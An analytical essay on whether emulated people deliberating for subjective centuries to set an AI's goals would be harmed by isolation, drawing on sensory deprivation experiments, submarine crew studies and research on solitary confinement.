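# Prolonged isolation and confinement studies as evidence about emulated people deliberating for subjective centuries

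## The proposal to let emulated people deliberate, and why isolation research bears on it

Brain emulation is a hypothetical technology: a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Some AI safety researchers have suggested using it to decide what goals a very powerful AI system should pursue, a question they don't trust themselves to answer in time. They would place emulated people in a virtual environment, give them decades or centuries to think about values, and have the AI act on their conclusions. Nobody can yet run such a deliberation. But psychologists have studied people who lived cut off from the world, alone or in small groups, for months and sometimes years in polar stations, mock spacecraft, submarines and prison cells. Their findings are the nearest thing to evidence about how a long deliberation in a closed environment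 might go wrong, though much of the dispute is over how relevant they are.

### Emulation, subjective time and speed-up

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, use "emulation" in a stronger sense than "simulation", reserving it for a model that reproduces a thing's inner mechanisms as well as its outward behaviour. They draw a comparison with weather forecasting. A forecaster can predict rain from statistics on previous days or by computing how the air moves. The two forecasts may agree on an ordinary day, but the computed one should do better in weather unlike any on record. The difference matters here because no records exist of how anybody thinks after two hundred years. A program that imitated a person's past behaviour would have no relevant data, whereas an emulation would at least compute an answer from the workings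 of that person's brain.

Human emulation is a long way off. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a recent collection of views from the MIT brain research institute, says that mapping a fly's brain took hundreds of scientists six years and estimates that mapping a mouse's will take another 10 to 15. Biologists finished the wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a one-millimetre worm, well before the fly's, but no one has yet emulated the worm's brain activity. Linssen and Koene assume for the sake of argument that human emulation will eventually arrive, and anyone asking how emulated people would deliberate has to do the same.

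Subjective time is time as the emulated person experiences it. Software can run faster or slower depending on the hardware, and Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, a blogger's introduction to the idea, points out that the same would hold for people who exist as software. The speed-up factor $k$ is subjective time divided by time on an outside clock:

$$k = \frac{T_{\text{subjective}}}{T_{\text{outside}}}$$

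If the computer runs the emulated people at 1,000 times real time, a subjective century takes 36.5 days and ten thousand subjective years take ten years. To fit ten thousand subjective years into 36.5 days, it would have to run them at 100,000 times real time.

The main attraction of the proposal is that sped-up emulated people could do a great deal of thinking before a deadline, but the speed-up also isolates them. If an emulated person running at a factor of 1,000 sends a question to a colleague outside who takes ten minutes to answer, the emulated person waits almost a week. If the colleague answers the next day, the wait is about two years and nine months. The scenario in Cold Takes has digital people keeping up friendships with biological ones by email and video call, which works at roughly normal speed but quickly becomes impractical at higher speeds. So even if the designers allowed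 unlimited contact with the outside, people running at high speed would in practice have only one another for company.

### Two proposals and a phrase

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for an approach in which designers specify a procedure that would discover the right goals for an AI, and tell the AI to follow the result, rather than writing the goals down themselves. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make one such procedure precise by defining the AI's goal as whatever a specific person would conclude in favourable circumstances with a powerful computer to help. As far as he knew, this was the first exact specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

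He later separated the proposal's two ideas in an exchange called *What is paul-boxing?*, after readers' nickname for the scheme. The first is to specify a person by putting them in a box, recording what goes in and what comes out, and taking the simplest model that fits the record. He thought other methods had mostly superseded this. The second, which he considered probably more important, is to extrapolate a person's values by seeing what they would do in a "favorable" environment. The result then depends on how favourable the environment is, and isolation research is relevant because it largely studies environments that turned out less favourable than their planners hoped.

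In the same exchange he answered the worry that minds are too fragile to specify in this way. He replied that a slightly wrong model of a person will make bad predictions, which let observers rule it out. That seems a fair answer to doubts about the model's accuracy, but it doesn't address the doubt about isolation, because a perfect model would also reproduce whatever effects thirty years alone would have on the person.

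The risk of breakdown matters even if the deliberation stays hypothetical. An AI might work out what the person would conclude without ever running the emulation. This could spare someone a great deal of misery, if emulations can feel any, but it wouldn't improve the conclusion. The goal is defined as whatever the person would choose, so if a person in that position would break down, the goal is what they would choose in that state.

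Tamsin Leake is, according to Leake's profile, co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, an organisation working on the theory of goal-directed agents. In Leake's plan, *The Peerless*, the AI does run the deliberation. The plan has three steps. The first is to scan human brains, or extract them from simulations of Earth. The second is to build a safe virtual environment where these people have all the time they need, either to work out how to make AI safe or to design a better environment for that work. The third is to give an artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do whatever people can do with their minds, the goal of implementing whatever the simulated deliberation determines.

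Leake wants the computation to be deterministic, so that the same starting state always leads to the same result. An AI with this goal should have an incentive to run the simulation accurately and leave the people inside it alone. This makes sense as protection against a manipulative AI, but it would also keep well-meaning outsiders from stepping in, unless a rescue had been written into the computation beforehand. Staff at a polar station can radio a doctor, whereas the people in Leake's simulation would have to fix their own problems and would need to be well enough to notice them.

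People also describe the idea less formally as letting versions of yourself think for ten thousand years. This wording is useful because it makes the time span plain.

### The locked house

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected to that phrase in *Would I think for ten thousand years?*, posted on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on 11 February 2019. He worried that thinking about morality for ten thousand years could lead to value drift, a change in a person's values through causes that the person would not, on reflection, accept as good reasons. He was much less worried about copies of himself spending a week on a set of theorems.

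Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about these questions for many years, asked under Armstrong's post why anyone had to solve value drift now, since the emulated person could spend the first few years working out how to guard against it. Dai thought it was more urgent that a person thinking alone for even a few years "would likely go crazy", so the designers would need a group and would have to get its social dynamics right at the start. He gave no evidence for this fairly strong empirical claim, and none of the other commenters asked for any.

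Another commenter asked whether the designers could leave that problem to the emulated people too. The reply was that somebody has to decide certain things before the deliberation begins: who joins the group, how members may interact, how the group reaches one answer when they disagree, and when they may change the rules. If those choices are bad, relations could deteriorate before the members have worked out how to improve their arrangements. This looks right, and it weakens the general strategy of leaving hard problems to the emulated people, because they would face this one before they could solve it.

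Armstrong began his answer to Dai by saying that in the preceding years he had found problems in such schemes that other people had not expected. The main one was in "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Armstrong expected that a deliberation begun without knowledge of those problems would have failed. He compared the idea to locking AI safety researchers in an isolated house without internet for ten years to see what they came up with. Everybody in the field, he said, would spot flaws in that plan beyond the waste of ten years of work. He suggested that if the same people were put in a simulation instead, critics would start thinking in the abstract and become readier to accept the plan.

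He thought a simulation would probably be more alienating than the house. Its designers would control things that nobody controls in a real house, but he could not tell how he would react to knowing that his mind, emotions and even tiredness could be manipulated. He concluded that planning one would take at least a lot of psychologists and some anthropologists, and Dai agreed.

The comparison is useful mainly because people really have locked volunteers in isolated buildings, if not for ten years. It swaps a question about a technology that doesn't exist for a question with data. It is also a little unfair to the better versions of the plan, since the designers of a simulation need not build a house at all; one commenter described a virtual town with at least thirty inhabitants, friends and family among them. (The same commenter imagined a research team one week ahead of its rivals and in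 need of five years' thought, which works out at a speed-up of about 260.)

Dai also expected that the real world would soon be alien enough to make values drift anyway, and that it might not be hard for a virtual environment to do better. Someone else in the thread asked what the alternative was. People who refuse the long deliberation still have to act, and they will act on less thought. The harm isolation does is therefore enough reason to reject the proposals only if the damage to people's judgement outweighs the value of the additional thinking and is worse than whatever would happen to their values outside.

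### The kinds of study

Most of the evidence comes from five bodies of research. All but the sensory deprivation experiments concern what psychologists call isolated and confined environments, where a person or small group is cut off from others and cannot easily leave.

A winter-over is a stay at an Antarctic station through the months when no one can normally arrive or leave. Crews often number between a dozen and fifty. They have real work to do and can't easily leave, so their isolation is more realistic than any a laboratory can arrange. But the winter also brings cold, darkness and, at inland stations, thin air, so a change in a crew member's mood or memory might come from any of these rather than from isolation.

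In a simulated mission, volunteers live sealed in a mock spacecraft or habitat on Earth. The organisers can control the diet, the schedule and the delay on messages, and can test the crew as often as the crew will tolerate. Crews typically have only four to eight people, so one difficult person can affect the whole result. The volunteers also know that they will be let out in an emergency.

Submarine patrols confine more than a hundred people together for two or three months at a time, with no daylight and limited contact with home. Navies choose and train these crews, who live under a strict hierarchy and a fixed rota of watches. The crews are therefore a poor model of philosophers arguing as equals, but a fairly good one of how routine and a chain of command can keep a confined group working.

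Prisoners in solitary confinement spend around 22 hours or more a day alone in a cell. Some stay for years and a few have stayed for decades, so this is the only one of these situations that comes near the time spans in the proposals. It's also the hardest to interpret, because prisoners don't choose it, officials often use it as punishment, and many prisoners were ill or in trouble before they entered it.

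Sensory deprivation experiments reduce what people see, hear and touch, or make it monotonous, usually for hours or days. In the classic studies, which began in the 1950s, volunteers lay on a bed in translucent goggles or floated in a tank of water. One commenter under Armstrong's post predicted that a single person in a crudely drawn virtual world would go crazy from lack of sensation. These experiments may be the right comparison for a badly made environment, but a well-made one might have little in common with them.

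### The argument in five premises

The case against long deliberation in a closed virtual environment is easier to examine in separate steps:

1. Long isolation changes people's mood, thinking, values or relations with the rest of their group.
2. Emulated deliberators (emulated people set to think through questions of value, alone or in a group) would be exposed to the causes of those changes.
3. The changes persist or grow with time.
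4. The virtual environment would not prevent them.
5. The changes would distort the conclusions that the deliberators reached.

If all five premises hold, then what emulated people conclude after a subjective century is a bad guide to what they would have endorsed after thinking well. The argument needs every premise, so each one adds doubt. Someone who gave each premise a probability of 80 percent and treated them as independent would give all five together about 33 percent. The premises are surely not independent, and each is a matter of degree, so the figure only illustrates how quickly the doubt accumulates. Dai's remark about going crazy, if true, establishes only the first premise, and only for one person.

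Emulated people might not meet all the same causes. They need not suffer from thin air, but a group in any environment could still see the same few faces at every meal. Which causes carry over also depends on how much biology the model contains. Linssen and Koene cite a 2008 roadmap that considered eleven levels of detail, from individual molecules to whole populations of neurons treated as a single equation, and they expect builders to trade detail against cost. An emulation that left out part of the chemistry of stress might bear confinement better than the person it came from, but it might also be a worse copy of that person, which would make it less clear whose values it was working out.

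The step about time has the least evidence behind it. The longest well-known simulated mission lasted 520 days, about a seventieth of a century, and ten thousand years would be some 7,000 times as long. Many studies also measure whether people recover once they get home, which is useful for astronauts but provides little evidence about emulated deliberators, who would do all their thinking before anybody let them out.

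The designers would have means of prevention that no station manager has, because, as Cold Takes notes, a virtual environment need not obey the rules of the real world. Cold Takes also suggests that a fairly simple environment with a virtual computer would be enough for most remote work. That may well be true, but an environment fit to live in for a hundred years would have to meet a much higher standard. Alan Jasanoff, one of the neuroscientists in the McGovern Institute collection, asks what would give such a life satisfaction or a sense of purpose, which comfortable rooms alone would not provide.

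Changes of this size would not necessarily spoil the conclusions, since a miserable person can reason correctly and a committee whose members loathe each other can still get the right answer. A change would matter if it affected the values themselves or the group's ability to consider objections. One commenter under Armstrong's post proposed running many copies of a person from slightly different starting points, for periods from a week to ten thousand years, to see whether they agree. This would catch accidents peculiar to a single run, but it would miss an effect of isolation that changed every copy in the same way, because the copies would still agree.

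The next sections test these premises. They start with the differences between sensory deprivation, confinement and social isolation, because writers on the subject often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

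## Sensory deprivation, confinement and social isolation told apart

A prisoner in solitary confinement and a sailor on a submarine are both isolated, but the sailor eats with dozens of colleagues. "Isolation" covers at least four conditions that can occur separately. Reduced sensation means less light, sound or touch than usual, with darkness and silence as the extreme. Monotony means that sensation continues but hardly varies, as it does for someone facing a blank wall in a bright room. Confinement here means living in a space small enough to restrict movement. Separation means being cut off from other people, either alone or in a small group.

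Zuckerman, Persky and colleagues (1968), in *Responses to confinement*, investigated sensory deprivation, social isolation and restricted movement as separate factors. They also included "set", the psychologists' term for what a person expects to happen. This was wise, because expectation may explain a good part of what earlier experimenters saw.

The main settings combine the four conditions differently:

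| Setting | Reduced sensation | Monotony | Small space | Separation from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprivation chamber | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though staff watch or listen |
| Solitary cell | Partly | Yes | Yes | Almost total |
| Submarine on patrol | Partly: no daylight and no view | Partly: same rooms and routine, but real work | Yes | From home, not from the crew |
| Antarctic station in winter | Partly: months of darkness at inland stations | Partly: same rooms and faces, but real work | Somewhat | From home, not from the crew |
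| Well-made virtual town | No | Partly: the scenery can vary, the company can't | No | From everyone outside, at high speed-up |

A deprivation chamber imposes all four conditions at once, so an experimenter can't tell which one made a volunteer hallucinate. A virtual town like the one proposed under Armstrong's post has little in common with such a chamber.

### The McGill and Manitoba experiments

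In 1951 psychologists at McGill University in Montreal began paying students to lie on a bed and do nothing. William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott published the first results in 1954. Each student lay in a sound-damped cubicle, wearing cardboard gauntlets over his forearms and hands and goggles that let in light but no shapes. According to Time's *Science*, a news report on the work, the wage was $20. Some students quit after a day anyway, while others lasted six days with short breaks for food.

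Many of the students hallucinated. One saw a set of gigantic false teeth float down a river on a raft. Another felt pellets from a small rocket ship hit his arm, and two felt that a second body was lying beside them on the bed. The visions stopped as soon as the students left the cubicle, but for up to 24 hours afterwards some had headaches, couldn't study and had poor handwriting.

The McGill group also gave the students mental tests before and after isolation, and their scores fell. Orne and Scheibe (1964), whose own experiment later cast doubt on this work, listed the other changes the group had reported by the end of the decade. Students couldn't concentrate and lost track of place and time. They made larger errors in the angles when they drew a figure from spoken directions without seeing the paper, and they tended to see objects as bigger than before. The group also studied whether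 isolation made people easier to persuade, which the later section on values and attitudes covers. Donald Hebb, whose laboratory this was, concluded that "the personality can be badly deformed" merely by changing what a person perceives.

*The pathology of boredom* (Heron, 1957) added childish emotional reactions and altered brain waves to the list. Heron called the cubicle a monotonous environment, which seems the better description because the goggles let in plenty of light but gave the students nothing to look at.

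At the University of Manitoba, John Zubek's group kept volunteers in darkness and silence, which comes closer to a true reduction of sensation. In 1960 they reported that isolated volunteers recognised fewer words from a list they had studied beforehand, and did worse on tests of motor coordination, than people who had not been isolated. The effects were inconsistent. Orne and Scheibe cited the paper both as one of the rare studies where deprivation had failed to change behaviour and as one where it had impaired thinking, presumably because the volunteers did worse on only some of the tests. Jack Vernon's group found the same general pattern as McGill, but it was less striking.

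### Orne and Scheibe's experiment

Martin Orne, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, had argued that volunteers pick up cues about what an experimenter expects, and that these cues, which he called "demand characteristics", shape what they do and feel. Deprivation laboratories had many such cues. One group made its volunteers sign a forbidding release form, and both Vernon's and Zubek's groups gave theirs a panic button. Orne and Karl Scheibe, a psychologist at Berkeley, wanted to know whether the cues could produce the same effects without deprivation.

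Orne and Scheibe recruited 20 male students, aged 18 to 25, at $2 an hour, and assigned them alternately to two groups of ten. Each student was to spend four hours alone in the same small, well-lit room, which had a desk, two comfortable chairs, a thermos of iced water and a sandwich. He could walk about, listen to the cars and birds outside, or add up random digits from a stack of about 2,000 sheets. Orne and Scheibe admitted that this was not really sensory deprivation.

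The introduction differed between the two groups. For ten of the students, the experimenter wore a white medical coat, asked about fainting and dizziness, and left a tray of drugs and instruments marked "Emergency Tray" in view. Each student signed a form releasing the hospital from legal responsibility. The experimenter then showed him a red button labelled "Emergency Alarm", told him not to hesitate to press it if things became difficult, and mentioned that a doctor was at hand. For the ten controls, the experimenter wore business clothes and left out the tray, the medical questions and the button. The experimenter told them that they were the comparison group for a sensory deprivation experiment and could knock on the window if they wanted to leave. Both groups were asked to report any hallucinations or disorientation.

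All twenty took ten tests on which earlier researchers had found effects of deprivation, and Orne and Scheibe derived 14 measures from them. The students with the panic button looked more "deprived" than the controls on 13 of the 14. Six of the differences were significant at the lenient 10 percent level, where chance would produce one or two, and a combined test of all 14 gave $p = 0.001$.

The students with the button also reported more symptoms. They described walls that wavered, objects on the desk that moved and coloured spots on the wall. Those who complained of mental dullness typically found that after about two hours they couldn't think about any serious topic for more than a few seconds. That symptom would be worrying in emulated people whose job might be to think. One student pressed the button and gave "disorganization of senses" as a reason. The experimenters had the impression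 that the men were "almost being tortured", whereas most of the controls rested, did some sums and seemed content. One control, however, became quite upset and knocked on the window three minutes before the end.

The experiment was small, and the experimenter who judged the symptoms had also worn the coat and so knew which group each student was in. The controls were told that they were the comparison group, which is reassuring. The difference between the groups therefore reflects both alarm in one and reassurance in the other, and the effect of alarm alone may be smaller. Still, the test results are hard to explain unless expectation played a substantial role.

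The McGill students need not have been pretending. Orne and Scheibe thought their own students really had suffered, and said their data gave no evidence about the effects of actual sensory loss. The early McGill findings are also partly defensible because the first volunteers could not have read about hallucinations that nobody had yet published. But goggles and gauntlets are themselves cues, and no experimenter can remove sensation without some equipment of this kind. Orne and Scheibe proposed keeping the deprivation constant and varying what people are told about its purpose. The McGill volunteers were frightened or at least forewarned, and without that comparison nobody can say how much of what happened to them was caused by the apparatus.

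Later experiments suggest that reduced sensation has some effect of its own. *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, describes an experiment in which volunteers reported more hallucinations, paranoid thoughts and low mood after 15 minutes in a chamber than after a break outside it. People already prone to hallucinations had by far the most distorted perceptions. However, the researchers had given everyone a panic button, despite Orne and Scheibe's warning 45 years earlier. The post also mentions a 2004 study in which healthy people had visual hallucinations after wearing a blindfold for 96 hours.

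Peter Suedfeld, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, did more than anyone to change the technique's reputation. He preferred the name "restricted environmental stimulation", since a chamber reduces stimulation without eliminating it, and he argued that frightening procedures had caused much of the distress in the early experiments. Therapists came to use a day in a dark, quiet room to help people stop smoking, and an hour in a flotation tank to help them relax. In *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues*, Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill (1991) gave the technique's by then benign reputation as their reason for re-examining Orne and Scheibe's result. These sessions show that low stimulation isn't harmful in itself, but they are short and people know when they will end, so they are no model for a subjective century.

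Emulated deliberators' expectations would also matter. Recruits from AI safety research might have read Dai's remark that a person thinking alone would likely go crazy, and responsible designers would presumably give them an emergency exit. Designers should include one, but present it as a routine safety feature.

### Submarine crews

Submarines provide evidence about confinement without solitude. Earls (1969) described about 140 men living in the "encapsulated world" of an American Polaris missile submarine for about 60 days at a time. They had company, skilled work and a date to look forward to.

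Estimates of how many submariners break down vary enormously with the method of counting. A navy manual reported 56 possible psychiatric casualties in 126,160 man-patrols (one man on one patrol) during the Second World War, or about one in 2,250. Satloff (1967), a psychiatrist at the submarine base in Groton, Connecticut, considered such statistics grossly inaccurate, partly because captains may have transferred troubled men under a face-saving label such as chronic seasickness. MacKenzie (2020), in *Revisiting the U.S. Navy Submarine Service Psychological Casualty Rate*, likewise traced the long-accepted wartime rate of about two cases per 1,000 submariners to incomplete data and faulty calculation.

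In his own count for 1965, Satloff found that 100 of 2,634 officers and men in a nuclear submarine squadron, or 3.8 percent, were referred to a psychiatrist. Forty-eight of them returned to full duty, and he put the loss to the service at 1.9 percent. Most of the 100 had passed psychological screening at submarine school.

Satloff's most useful comparison is between operational crews at sea and crews whose submarines were in the shipyard for construction or overhaul. The operational crews made up 47 percent of the men and accounted for 49 of the 100 cases. The shipyard crews therefore had problems at nearly the same rate, which is evidence against confinement under water as the main cause. Few of the patients blamed the submarine. But missile submarines had the highest referral rate of any group Satloff saw, ahead of attack submarines, diesel submarines, surface ships and shore duty. Policy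 may partly explain this, because the navy wanted commanders to refer men in doubtful cases when national security was at stake.

*Analysis of health data from 10 years of Polaris submarine patrols* (Tansey, Wilson and Schaefer, 1979) uses records from 885 patrols between 1963 and 1973. It counts only illnesses that kept a man off duty for at least one day. By that standard, the submarines had nine neuropsychiatric cases per million man-days, compared with six in the surface fleet and 18 among civilians aged 25 to 34. For a crew of 140 on 60-day patrols, the submarine rate works out to about one case every 13 patrols.

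Tansey and colleagues suggested, without supporting data, that two months of isolation might explain the excess over the surface fleet. But later in the same paper they concluded that isolation had no effect, citing a study of 554 missions in which the rate was no higher during patrol than in the period before it. That conclusion is too strong, because men can be miserable without missing a watch, and the period before a patrol includes the refit, which is not restful.

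*Submarine medicine as an analog for spaceflight* (Prucka, Shelhamer and Cordero, 2026) cites a review of 360 of these patrols in which more than 95 percent of dental and psychiatric problems led to no sick days. If that held for psychiatric problems alone, the true number would be at least twenty times the number recorded under the sick-day standard, or one or two complaints per patrol. Questionnaires produce even higher figures. *Morale* (2021), an article on the military news site StrategyPage, reports that 108 of 511 Chinese submariners who took a standard mental health survey, about one in five, had symptoms of mental stress. However, a symptom reported on a questionnaire is much less serious than a referral.

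Shenbergerhess (2019), in *Dolphin Docs Mental Health Providers Embedded in the Submarine Community*, attributed 30 percent of all personnel losses in the American submarine force to mental health diagnoses. These losses led the navy to start attaching mental health staff to its squadrons in 2013.

### Sleep and mood over a patrol

Very few studies, two of them French, have assessed submariners' psychological state during a patrol. *Psychological monitoring in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, a 2026 review, describes routine assessment at sea as rare, partly because of watch schedules and radio silence.

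Trousselard, Leger and colleagues (2015), in *Sleeping under the Ocean*, recorded the brain activity of 19 sleeping submariners on days 21 and 51 of a 70-day patrol. The men had no phone, internet or family contact, but the lighting followed a 24-hour day and their shifts were regular. They slept for an average of 406 minutes on day 21 and 393 on day 51, a difference well within chance. Their stress hormone levels hardly changed either. Of six mood scores, only confusion worsened significantly, from 0.9 to 2.3. The researchers took this as a sign that crews cope well. That seems right for sleep, but the evidence is less reassuring for mood, because all six scores worsened and 19 men are too few to detect a modest decline. The study also took no measurements before departure, so it could not detect changes in the first three weeks.

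Martin-Krumm, Lefranc and colleagues (2021), in *Is Regular Physical Activity Practice During a Submarine Patrol an Efficient Coping Strategy?*, did assess their subjects before departure, 29 men on another French missile submarine. The men's average score for positive emotion fell from about 4.0 before the patrol to 3.1 late in it, and was back at about 4.0 a month after their return. Their sense of being active and energetic fell and recovered in the same way. Exercise on board did not prevent the decline in mood. But negative emotion was also slightly lower late in the patrol than before it. This looks more like dulled feeling than distress, although worry about leaving home may have inflated the earlier negative scores.

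Confinement is only one possible cause of the effects seen in submarine crews. *Circadian misalignment on submarines and other non-24-h environments*, a 2020 review, describes a ten-week patrol on which the normal daily rise and fall in submariners' happiness and energy disappeared. American crews of that period typically worked six hours and rested twelve, so their "day" lasted 18 hours. *Reduced physical activity during submarine deployment*, a 2026 review, lists raised carbon dioxide, lack of sunlight and inactivity as further stresses. An emulated person need not face any of these, so submarine studies probably overstate the effect of a small space alone.

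Submarine studies may also understate what deliberators would go through, because a submarine's routine protects its crew. In *Implementation of Research Protocols Assessing Sleep and Circadian Rhythms*, Fernandes, Leite and colleagues (2026) asked 30 Portuguese submariners to wear wrist monitors and keep diaries before, during and after a mission. Two-thirds found this more of a nuisance ashore than at sea, and almost all of them credited the structured routine on board. The finding covers only the burden of taking part in a study, but it suggests how much a fixed schedule can help people keep up a tedious task. People deliberating for a subjective century would have to invent a schedule and keep to it. Earls also observed that crews get rid of people who don't fit, but a closed deliberation would have nowhere to send them.

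### What a virtual environment would impose

Emulated people would experience reduced sensation only through a fault in their construction, such as crude simulation of sight, sound and touch, or having no body and only a text screen. In the worst case, an emulated brain that received no input at all would be more completely deprived than any subject at McGill or Manitoba, and would have no microphone to call for help. Richer simulation would be an obvious, if expensive, remedy for both reduced sensation and cramped quarters, since virtual space needn't be small. But even a large virtual town would confine its residents unless the designers provided a way to leave.

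Monotony is harder to classify. Designers can vary the weather and the scenery and provide more books than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they can't so easily vary the company or the task. Heron's students ran out of things to look at within hours. Emulated deliberators might still have things to say to each other for decades, and no chamber experiment provides evidence about monotony that develops that slowly.

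Running people at high speed separates them from the outside world, however well the builders design their environment. The builders can choose how many people go in together. One person running alone would be in something like a comfortable solitary cell, and a group would be like a submarine crew with better quarters and no date of return. The studies of small crews are therefore relevant to every version of the proposal that runs a group at high speed, while the McGill hallucinations are mainly a warning against building the environment badly.

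## Whether it matters that confinement is chosen

Most of the alarming evidence about people living alone comes from prisoners, whereas a long deliberation would presumably use volunteers. Volunteers might escape the harm seen in prisoners if coercion caused it, but their willingness would offer little protection if the cause was isolation.

"Voluntary" can mean four things, and a person can have some without the others. Consent is agreement at the start. Exit is a continuing right to leave without consequences the person can't bear. Control is a say over daily life, such as when to sleep, what to read and whom to see. Purpose is a reason for being there that the person endorses. A submariner has consented and may well believe in the mission, but he can't leave and doesn't set his own watches. Hebb's students at McGill had consent and exit but almost no control, and their reason for being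 there was the $20 they were paid.

Consent may make it permissible to confine someone, and it may also make the confinement less harmful. But confinement can be permissible and still do as much harm, just as an operation leaves a wound even when the patient agreed to it.

### Symptoms in solitary confinement

Much of the modern argument goes back to *Psychopathological Effects of Solitary Confinement* (Grassian, 1983), a psychiatrist's account of 14 prisoners at Walpole, a maximum-security prison in Massachusetts. Their cells measured about 1.8 by 2.7 metres. In August 1979 officers shut the solid steel outer doors and took away radios, televisions and everything to read except a Bible. The men sued over these new conditions, not over solitary confinement in general. Grassian and a colleague interviewed each man for half an hour. By then the men had spent between 11 days and 10 months in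 isolation, with a median of two months.

Eleven of the 14 prisoners had become painfully sensitive to noises or smells, and ten described massive anxiety. Eight had trouble with thinking, concentration or memory, and four of those had confused episodes they could only partly remember. Seven reported distorted perceptions, including hearing voices, and alone in their cells they had no easy way to check whether a guard had really spoken. All 14 said their symptoms eased quickly, usually within hours, when they got a break from isolation.

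Grassian's sample of fourteen litigants had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence of how common such reactions are. He expected the prisoners to exaggerate but found that they played their symptoms down, so he pressed them on gaps in their accounts. His questions may have uncovered symptoms they were hiding, but Orne's work on volunteers' expectations raises the possibility that they also suggested some. One prisoner said he had started cutting his wrists on arrival because it seemed "the only way to get out of here", so some of what looks like damage from isolation may be an attempt to end it.

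The psychologist Craig Haney used a better sample in *Mental Health Issues in Long-Term Solitary and "Supermax" Confinement* (2003). He interviewed 100 randomly chosen prisoners in the isolation unit at Pelican Bay in California. Of these, 91 percent reported anxiety, 84 percent confused thinking, 77 percent lasting depression and 41 percent hallucinations, and 70 percent felt close to a breakdown. Haney also asked about tingling sensations, which need not indicate distress, and only 19 percent reported them, so the prisoners were probably not agreeing to everything. But he interviewed them only once, after they had entered isolation, so we can't tell from his study what they were like before.

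Haney also compared the Pelican Bay prisoners with 31 prisoners in protective custody, whom two other researchers had studied. These men lived in similar isolation, but for their own safety, and many had "volunteered" for it. Across 18 symptoms, the Pelican Bay rates averaged 14.5 percentage points higher. This difference is consistent with the idea that choice protects people, but depression was equally common in both groups, and 42 percent of the men in protective custody had hallucinations. Their choice was also limited, because a prisoner who asks for protection may be choosing between isolation and an attack.

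Haney wrote that no study published up to then had failed to find harm where confinement was nonvoluntary, it lasted over ten days, and the people confined could not end it at will. That claim leaves open whether chosen seclusion is harmful. In a later review, *The Psychological Effects of Solitary Confinement* (2018), he called the findings of harm since the early nineteenth century "strikingly consistent", though by then there was a large exception.

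### The Colorado study

*A Longitudinal Study of Administrative Segregation* (O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, 2013) followed 270 male prisoners in Colorado for a year. The researchers expected segregated men to deteriorate, and mentally ill men to deteriorate faster. Two of the five groups, one with mental illness and one without, were being sent to a prison where each man spent about 23 hours a day alone. Two matching groups went back to the general prison population, and the fifth lived in a prison for people with acute psychiatric symptoms. About every three months, the men filled in a 53-item questionnaire about their psychological symptoms over the past week.

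All five groups improved slightly, quickly at first and then more slowly. The group a man belonged to accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in starting scores and none of the variation in how scores changed. Segregated men without mental illness reported more symptoms than similar men in the general population, but they had done so from the first test. The results surprised O'Keefe and colleagues, who had seen people in crisis in segregation. Their best guess was that all the men had joined the study at a bad moment and then adapted.

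Human Rights Watch (2011) reported that prisoners' lawyers and some of their psychiatric experts reacted with "angry concern" because they feared the results would undercut their efforts to limit segregation. In a critique published by Solitary Watch (2010), Grassian accused the researchers of leaving out data that contradicted their conclusions. In the National Institute of Corrections' *The Effects of Solitary Confinement*, Peter Scharff Smith asked whether segregation had harmed the men before the study began and whether the groups had stayed separate.

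Maureen O'Keefe replied in the National Institute of Justice's *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study* (2017), conceding that the first test came after an average of 30 days in segregation and that some men moved between conditions during the year. The study had omitted records of mental health crises, but she pointed out that about twice as many men had crises in the psychiatric prison as in the mentally ill group in segregation. Taken at face value, those counts would mean that the psychiatric prison was more harmful.

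The late first test is a serious flaw if most of the damage happens in the first month, but it doesn't explain all of the results. The comparison men had typically been in segregation too while they waited for their hearings, and then left it. If relief comes within hours, as Grassian's prisoners said, these men should have improved relative to the ones who stayed, but on the questionnaire they didn't. This counts against the view that any solitary confinement ruins nearly everyone within months.

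The Colorado study is weaker evidence about harsher regimes. Its prisoners could usually earn a television after a week and could follow courses in their cells. They could also work towards leaving the prison, which required completing three televised classes of three months each. Compared with the prisoners at Walpole, who were kept behind closed steel doors, they seem to have had some control and a way out, though a distant one. But nobody varied those features, so the contrast is only suggestive.

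### Pooled results and newer work

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of separate studies, have not settled whether segregation harms prisoners more than ordinary imprisonment does. Morgan, Gendreau and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative syntheses of the effects of administrative segregation on inmates' well-being*, tentatively concluded that it may not. Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020), in *Shedding Light on “the Hole”*, objected that 48 to 67 percent of the effect sizes for psychological symptoms in that analysis came from the Colorado study alone.

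Luigi and colleagues pooled five studies with 4,517 prisoners. They gave the Colorado study no special weight and used only its first three months of data. Prisoners who had been in solitary confinement scored 0.45 standard deviations worse on symptom scales than those who had not (95 percent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average prisoner from solitary was worse off than about 67 percent of the prisoners who had not been there. The gap was 0.41 for anxiety and depression, 0.38 for hostility and 0.35 for psychotic symptoms. The overall gap grew to 0.51 when they dropped a study made up entirely of mentally ill prisoners. They had no consistent data on how long prisoners had spent in isolation, so their result can't be used to estimate the effect of longer stays.

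The two analyses are closer than their conclusions suggest. Both teams found moderate effects, but they disagreed about which symptoms were affected and how much ordinary prison would explain. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025) gives Morgan's figures as 0.39 for anxiety and 0.61 for general health, with no effect on mood, psychosis, thinking or self-harm. Luigi and colleagues say Morgan's analysis found a significant effect on mood, perhaps because they count anxiety as mood.

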